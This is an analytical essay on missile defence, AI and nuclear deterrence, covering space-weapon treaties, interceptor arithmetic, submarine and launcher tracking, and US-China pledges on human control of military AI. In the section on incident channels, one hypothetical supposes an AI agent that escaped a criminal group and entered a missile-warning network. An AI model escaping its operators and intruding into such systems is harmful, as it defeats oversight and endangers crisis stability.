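The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit but allows conventional interceptors there. Russia and China have proposed a treaty against placing any weapon in space, and in 2025 they again called for negotiations on it.

The draft treaty proposed by Russia and China would bar the United States from putting interceptors in orbit but let both countries keep their ground-based anti-satellite missiles. A fairer bargain would at least add a ban on destructive tests of those missiles, which the United States has already promised not to carry out.

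Outsiders would easily notice a constellation of several thousand interceptors, but a handful would be hard to distinguish from other satellites that can change orbit. A ban on flight tests would be simpler to check, because foreign radars could watch the tests. In the next round of the American competition, companies have to launch an interceptor to a set point in space, with $126 million for every team that succeeds, according to the Arms Control Association. These tests are due to begin in 2027, so a ban that came much later would have to deal with weapons that companies had already flown.

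### Making military AI recognisable

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, say AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its civilian and military uses look alike and are so mixed together that any inspection thorough enough to verify a limit would also expose military and commercial secrets. States can accept nuclear inspections more easily because inspecting a power station reveals little about the rest of their forces.

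Vaynman and Volpe would therefore leave AI itself unrestricted and make its military uses recognisable. The leading states and companies would form a "cartel" with common rules. They would watermark military systems, run them on separate hardware and networks, and record how the systems reach decisions so that auditors could check the record. Members would share military AI only with countries that accepted the rules. Vaynman and Volpe argue that companies would join to win government contracts and avoid exclusion from markets.

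Rocketry provides a loose precedent. In the 1960s, ICBMs and space rockets had similar launch sites. The superpowers later moved their missiles into hardened silos and kept their space rockets above ground. This made the two easy to tell apart, although nobody had planned it as arms control.

Vaynman and Volpe accept that members would be tempted to cheat. Their scheme works only if a secret lead would be short and bring no large advantage, and if the rules didn't expose sensitive information. A cap on interceptors would help keep the advantage small by limiting how much a secret improvement in software could achieve. Without a cap, a hidden advance that worked across thousands of interceptors might be well worth cheating for.

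The proposal is of little use for missile defence, however, because rivals already know that the software in a GMD kill vehicle is military. They want to know how often it mistakes a decoy for a warhead, which a watermark doesn't reveal. If the United States proved the software's error rate to Chinese inspectors, it would help the people who design China's decoys. The proposal is more useful for the general models behind the shield, because it would show whether a company's civilian data centre was also doing military work.

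Fujimoto and Benz explain that no instrument can yet measure what a trained model will do in a way that experts on both sides would accept. By contrast, inspectors under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles could tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical on the outside by measuring the neutrons its warheads gave off. Fujimoto and Benz suspect it is too early for a treaty on military AI and see more promise in confidence-building measures, such as sharing information about research.

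Separating military from civilian AI would also have major drawbacks. The Pentagon would lose some of the speed it hopes to gain by buying commercial models, and China would have to split civilian and defence industries that it has deliberately been combining.

Even modest steps have met resistance. In August 2026, 41 countries led by the United States asked for advance notice of ballistic missile launches. China dismissed the request as political theatre and Russia said it needed a detailed explanation, according to RuNews24.ru's *«Политический спектакль»* (2026). Such notice would reveal few secrets and make a boost-phase defence less likely to fire at a test missile.

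On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi and Putin agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The full text, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention missile defence or AI, and it sets no timetable or format for the talks. If the talks take place, Russia and China will probably want to discuss Golden Dome, and the United States will probably want to discuss China's silos.

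## Missile defence, first strikes and decisions in a crisis

Russia and China object to Golden Dome partly because it could block their retaliation after an American first strike. A defence that could stop only a small share of a full attack might still stop most of the missiles launched by a badly damaged force. That possibility can change how governments behave in a crisis even if nobody plans to strike first.

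### What 60 interceptors can do

Suppose a country has 60 interceptors, each with a 70% chance of destroying a warhead, and its rival has 300 warheads. In a full attack, the interceptors destroy 42 warheads and 258 get through. If the country instead strikes first and leaves its rival with only 30 warheads, it can fire two interceptors at each one, and 9% of them, or about three, get through.

| Warheads left to retaliate with | Get through without a shield | Get through with 60 interceptors |
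|---|---|---|
| 300 (no first strike) | 300 | 258 |
| 150 | 150 | 108 |
| 60 | 60 | 18 |
| 30 | 30 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 15 | 0.1 |

Better software also makes more difference after a first strike than against a full attack. If AI raised the kill probability to 0.85, the shield would stop only nine more warheads in the full attack, but its chance of stopping all 30 surviving warheads would rise from 6% to about 50%. A rival could therefore see a modest upgrade as a step towards disarming it, even if the country had bought the upgrade to defend against North Korea.

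Decoys undo much of this. If each of the 30 warheads travels with five convincing decoys, the shield faces 180 objects and can shoot at a third of them. On average it destroys seven warheads, and 23 get through. The shield therefore adds much to a first strike only if it can tell warheads from decoys.

### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

An attacker trying to leave a rival with 30 of its 300 warheads would have to destroy weapons that the rival has worked hard to hide. Missile silos are easy to find because they don't move, but destroying one takes an almost direct hit. Submarines and truck-mounted missiles are much easier to destroy once found.

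On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed the search for submarines. Seawater blocks nearly all radar and radio waves. Low-frequency sound travels far, but the ocean distorts it and is full of other noise. Modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with one another.

AI might help find submarines by combining many weak signals from underwater microphones, magnetic sensors that respond to a steel hull, and satellite radar that might pick up a faint wake on the surface. Pimpale proposes a large constellation of radar satellites, plus others that use lasers to detect even a stationary submarine at depths of up to 200 metres, though only in clear weather. Underwater drones would follow each submarine, because the satellites could reveal its position only from time to time.

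Continuous tracking is essential because a position goes out of date quickly. A submarine travelling at 10 km/h could be anywhere in an area of about 300 km² an hour after the last sighting, and about 180,000 km² after a day.

Submarine crews would also respond, perhaps by jamming sensors or playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Russian and Chinese submarines can stay near home, where their own navies can protect them and remove foreign sensors. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable means of retaliation for at least 20 years. But from the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic.

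AI is better suited to finding mobile launchers. American satellites and aircraft probably already collect more data than analysts can read, and China has paraded its launchers through Beijing, which provides pictures to train on. Software that found launchers faster would shrink the area an attacker had to bombard. If a launcher could drive at 60 km/h in any direction, it could reach any point in an area of about 2,800 km² during a 30-minute missile flight. If the attacker instead fired from a submarine 2,000 km away on a low trajectory, which Pimpale says takes about ten minutes, the area would fall to about 310 km².

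The defender can reverse that with simple means. Doubling the launcher's speed quadruples the area it could be in after a given time. Tunnels, dummy trucks and netting over roads also help, and none of these measures requires advanced AI.

### Every part at once, with no rehearsal

Finding most of the weapons isn't enough. Suppose the rival has six missile submarines and 40 mobile launchers, and the attacker has a 95% chance of finding and destroying each one. The chance of destroying all 46 is 0.95^46, or about 9%. Even with a 99% chance for each, the chance of destroying them all would be only 63%.

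A shield could stop some of the surviving weapons, but the type of launcher that survives matters as much as the number. Sixty interceptors would be more than enough against two or three single-warhead launchers. According to Winter-Levy, a submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. If one escaped with just 100 aboard and fired them all, about 58 would get through.

The calculation also treats each failure as independent, but in a real strike one early mistake could cause the rest of the attack to fail. If the rival detected the first missiles and launched its own before they landed, even an excellent map of the rival's silos and trucks would be of little use to the attacker.

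The attacker might therefore try to disable the rival's nuclear command network as well, perhaps with an AI-assisted cyberattack. Winter-Levy considers this the hardest route to assess. An intrusion might delay the rival's response while other weapons struck. But nobody can test it on the real network without appearing to start an attack, and some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground. Cutting off a country's leaders might not stop retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case an attack destroys the government, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to retaliate if its leaders were dead.

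James Fearon considers it decisive that a disarming strike can't be fully rehearsed. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that such a strike depends on thousands of uncertain steps, so even a very capable AI could not reliably estimate its chance of success. Exercises and simulations can test many of the parts, but they can't show how the rival's real forces would react. GMD has had some interception tests, but a disarming strike against a nuclear power would be launched without a full test.

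### Would deterrence survive a large lead in AI?

Pimpale lists six things an attacker would need:

- to prevent the rival from launching on warning;
- to destroy its submarines;
- to destroy its mobile launchers;
- to destroy its silos;
- to intercept whatever survived;
- to overcome the reluctance to use nuclear weapons at all.

Pimpale thinks these have been too expensive rather than physically impossible, and that a country with a large lead in AI could afford to pursue them all at once by the mid-2030s. Even the last might become easier, because very accurate missiles could destroy silos with small warheads, which Pimpale estimates might cut the deaths from millions to tens of thousands.

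Winter-Levy, Lalwani and Fearon think deterrence will probably survive, largely because they see uncertainty as a bigger obstacle for an attacker than cost. An attacker can spend more on satellites and drones, but it still has to be almost sure that none of the submarines it is following is a decoy. Pimpale's interceptors are important to this argument because a cheaper shield would let the attacker act with less certainty, since a few missed launchers might not matter.

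The two sides also disagree about who pays more to adapt. Pimpale points out that a country behind in AI could spend more on each new silo than the leader would spend to defeat it. Winter-Levy and Fearon emphasise cheap responses such as netting and decoys, or weapons that avoid the shield. Fearon also cites Andrew Lim's suggestion that missile submarines could hide in large lakes, such as Baikal in Russia or Qinghai in China, beyond the reach of foreign navies. Both sides can be right, because a silo costs far more than a net. Who pays more depends on whether the cheap measures keep working as sensors improve.

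They differ most in their assumptions about speed. Winter-Levy compares how fast a lead in AI becomes usable military capability with how fast the rival adapts. For example, one side might need six months to develop software that finds mobile launchers in existing satellite images, while its rival needs 18 months to build enough dummy launchers and tunnels. If both start at the same time, the rival is exposed for a year. If the rival starts a year later because it is slow to notice the breakthrough, it is exposed for two years.

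Winter-Levy accepts that such windows could open, particularly because rivals might not notice an improvement in how analysts process data. Lalwani says a very fast takeoff, in which AI goes from below human ability to far above it within weeks or months, could change the conclusion altogether. But improving software, the fastest route, is also the least complete, because software can't find a submarine that no sensor has recorded. The satellites, drones and interceptors in Pimpale's scenario would take years to build, and the rival would see them being built.

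How much damage a leader would accept is a political question. In one school of thought, losing even a few cities is so terrible that destroying 90% of a large arsenal brings no real advantage. In the other, called damage limitation, the difference between losing two cities and losing 20 is enormous. Winter-Levy says American policy has long followed the second view. That view makes a shield more valuable, but also gives a rival more reason to doubt that a few surviving missiles will deter the United States.

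The sceptics have the better argument about Russia, which has submarines, mobile launchers and thousands of warheads. An attacker could lose dozens of cities through a single serious mistake. Pimpale's scenario is more plausible against a small force with few submarines, such as North Korea's, where a good search might let the attacker destroy all but a handful of missiles and leave the rest for its missile defences to intercept.

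### What fear alone can do

Fear of a disarming strike can be dangerous even if such a strike is impossible. If the rival with 300 warheads waits until an attack has landed and fires its 30 survivors, about three get through the shield. If it launches all 300 on warning, 258 get through. The shield therefore increases the advantage of launching early over waiting from ten times as many warheads delivered to almost 100 times as many.

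The shield therefore makes launch on warning more tempting, which raises the risk that the rival will respond to a false alarm. The rival could instead make its forces harder to destroy. If 150 of its warheads could survive a first strike, 108 would get through the shield even after it had waited out the attack, so its leaders would have less reason to launch on warning. But protecting the warheads takes time and money, whereas a government can change its launch orders in a day.

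Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, describe other dangerous remedies. The American president alone can order a nuclear launch, as far as the public knows. If an AI-guided drone might assassinate the president, the government could give more people that authority, but each of them might misuse it or make a mistake. A frightened state could also build a dead-hand system that fires unless someone regularly tells it not to. Or it could threaten to detonate a large hidden stockpile on its own soil, which no interceptor could stop and which could cause a nuclear winter. Goldstein and Salib don't predict these steps, and they doubt that AI could easily disable existing arsenals.

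Smaller changes carry risks too. On 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy mentions driving the trucks that carry nuclear missiles faster, and having crews communicate less so that nobody can intercept their signals. Both make the weapons harder to find but an accident more likely.

The rival could also attack the systems it fears. Destroying satellites would open gaps through which launchers could move, but if those satellites also gave warning of missile launches, their owner might think a nuclear attack had begun. Pimpale expects the country that is behind to consider sabotaging its rival's AI training or chip supply, which it would have to do before the leader had trained sufficiently capable models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think preventive war is particularly plausible when the leading country can't credibly promise not to use its advantage to dominate others.

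Karl Mueller is less alarmed. He argues that an AI race would lead to war only if leaders acquired a motive to attack and deterrence failed. Leaders rarely take large risks knowingly, and both the United States and China could respond devastatingly to a major attack. China might prefer to let American companies make the discoveries and then copy them. Mueller worries more about small, covert operations, which are harder to trace and therefore harder to deter, and could still escalate.

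Mueller's chapter also finds little historical evidence that wars start by accident, which is a good reason not to assume that every malfunction leads to catastrophe. But most of that history concerns wars that leaders had days or weeks to consider, and they might have only minutes to decide whether to launch on warning.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the American AI industry resilient enough to withstand an attack, so that rivals have less to gain from attacking it. Backup data centres have an advantage over interceptors because they don't threaten any country's ability to retaliate.

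### The case for a limited shield

A limited shield can also make a crisis safer. It works best against one or a few missiles, including any launched by mistake or without permission. Suppose three warheads are heading for Washington and the defence fires four interceptors at each, with each interceptor having a 70% chance of destroying its target. The defence then has a 98% chance of stopping all three warheads, or 93% if there is a 5% chance that a shared part of the system fails. Without a shield, an accidental launch could kill a million people and leave a president under great pressure to retaliate.

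The same shield makes small nuclear threats less useful because an attacker would need so many missiles that the attack would no longer look limited, as in the five-base example.

Defending retaliatory forces is easier than defending cities, because only some of them have to survive. Suppose an attacker sends two warheads at each of 100 missile silos, and each warhead that arrives has an 80% chance of destroying its silo. With no defence, four silos survive on average. If the defender has 60 interceptors, it can secretly choose 15 silos and fire two interceptors at each of the 30 warheads approaching them. About 13 of those 15 survive, as do three of the other 85, so the defender keeps 16 silos instead of four. The attacker doesn't know which 15 the defender will choose, so it would have to send extra warheads at all 100.

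The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed some defence of missile silos, and the American site in North Dakota guarded silos. Short-range interceptors are suited to this task, and they could not protect distant cities from retaliation.

The strongest part of the case is probably that missile defence gives a president more time to decide. A leader who expects three warheads to destroy the capital within 20 minutes may feel forced to order retaliation, or hand over authority, before anyone knows whether the warning is real. If the defence will probably stop the warheads, the president can wait. Defence crews still have to decide quickly whether to fire the interceptors, but launching an interceptor by mistake usually does far less harm than launching an ICBM by mistake.

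The United States already has submarines that could retaliate even if every silo were destroyed, so it doesn't need a shield just to keep weapons in reserve. But submarine crews normally need an order from someone with the authority to give it, so an attack that killed those people could prevent retaliation. This favours Guetlein's first stage, which is partly meant to stop such a decapitation strike. Mobile command posts and clear rules of succession would also help, and they would work against threats that avoid interceptors.

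These benefits depend on the shield's size and location, and on which country faces it. Sixty interceptors do little to threaten Russia's ability to retaliate, because far more than 30 of its warheads would probably survive any attack. They might worry China more, and they could threaten most of North Korea's force. A shield that protects Americans from North Korean blackmail could therefore also lead North Korea to fire earlier in a crisis, or in larger salvos. The United States may reasonably accept that risk.

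The stabilising effect also weakens if the United States adds thousands of interceptors, or if it buys the means to find mobile launchers at the same time, because a rival would then have to consider that ability together with the shield. A shield doesn't give a president more time if the attack avoids it, for example with a cruise missile from a ship offshore. A president who trusts the shield too much might also take risks that a more vulnerable president would avoid.

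### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

In November 2024, President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House and the Chinese government both said so in their summaries, according to BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024).

The 2026 talks were broader but produced less precise language. Before Xi's state visit to Washington in September, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is". Xi said at the White House that AI development must always remain under human control (Los Angeles Times, *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI*, 2026).

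On 25 September the White House announced a dialogue with China on AI's risks and benefits, and a communication channel for AI incidents. China confirmed both the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements. The main difference is that the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, instead of "AI".

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He also described the agreement more narrowly, as a rule that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

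The two versions would affect missile defence very differently. Taken literally, a rule about any military decision would forbid a Patriot battery from firing automatically at a salvo of rockets. A rule about major operations probably would not, though firing hundreds of orbital interceptors over China might count as a major operation. Neither version would prevent launch on warning, because a president who has five minutes to accept a computer's assessment is still a human making the decision.

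No written statement from the talks contains the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In China's account, published in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi calls for cooperation against AI's safety risks and repeats the phrase about human control, but the account doesn't mention a specific military rule. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it.

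Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear rules on which decisions people must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. According to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), Trump announced "joint guardrails" after the meeting but also said that "whoever wins SI wins". The agreement therefore does little to slow the race, though the two governments could still build something more useful on it.

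### Incident channels and launch notices

An incident channel would be most useful for events that unfold over hours, and would not help a boost-phase defence that has only ten seconds to fire. Suppose staff at an American warning centre find an AI agent inside their network and suspect China. Chinese officials could say that the agent had escaped from a criminal group, and send technical details that help the Americans remove it. The Americans might not believe them, but could check some of the details before deciding what to do.

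The United States and China have agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents, but neither has said which incidents would justify using it or what information it would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Aalok Mehta of CSIS told the Los Angeles Times that how useful a hotline is would depend on who staffs it and how much each government prioritises it. For missile warning, the staff would need to be able to reach people at any hour who know about launches and computer networks.

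The United States and Russia already have nuclear risk reduction centres that operate around the clock. On 11 September 2001 the American government used the link between them to assure the Kremlin that its heightened alert was not aimed at Russia. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests that China create a centre too. A Chinese centre could also send and receive advance notice of missile tests and space launches. The United States and Russia have a notification agreement, as do Russia and China, but the United States and China do not.

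Suppose warning officers believe that one in 1,000 launches from a rival's territory is an attack. The rival announces 95% of its harmless launches and never announces an attack. An announced launch is almost certainly safe, but the chance that an unannounced one is an attack rises from 0.1% to about 2%. Because announcing most launches makes each unannounced one more alarming, notification works best when it is nearly complete. A dishonest government could disguise one or two missiles as a test, but it could hardly disguise a salvo of hundreds.

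In August, 41 countries called for at least 24 hours' notice of launches, including the missile's class, launch area, planned path and launch window (Gokce, 2026, *41 nations urge 24-hour advance notice for ballistic missile, space launches*). They were responding to China's test of a submarine-launched missile on 6 July. An American official said China gave two hours' notice at best and failed to warn some affected countries (Bloomberg, 2026, *US Criticizes China Over Nuclear Missile Test in Pacific Ocean*).

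China says its notice of the missile test was sufficient and voluntary. It also says that it has never joined the Hague Code of Conduct, the voluntary arrangement the United States cited, and that it has tested fewer ICBMs than any of the other four recognised nuclear powers, according to Global Times' *China rejects US-led statement on missile test notification, warns against ‘political manipulation’* (2026). China seems to object to being required to give notice rather than to giving it, which leaves some room for an agreement.

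American officials have also asked China for launch notices in confidential talks in Geneva, New York and Casablanca, according to the Wall Street Journal's sources, as relayed in Kommersant's *WSJ*. The Americans also accused China of secret low-yield nuclear tests and proposed radiation and seismic sensors to check for them. China denies the tests. It would find launch notices much easier to accept than the sensors.
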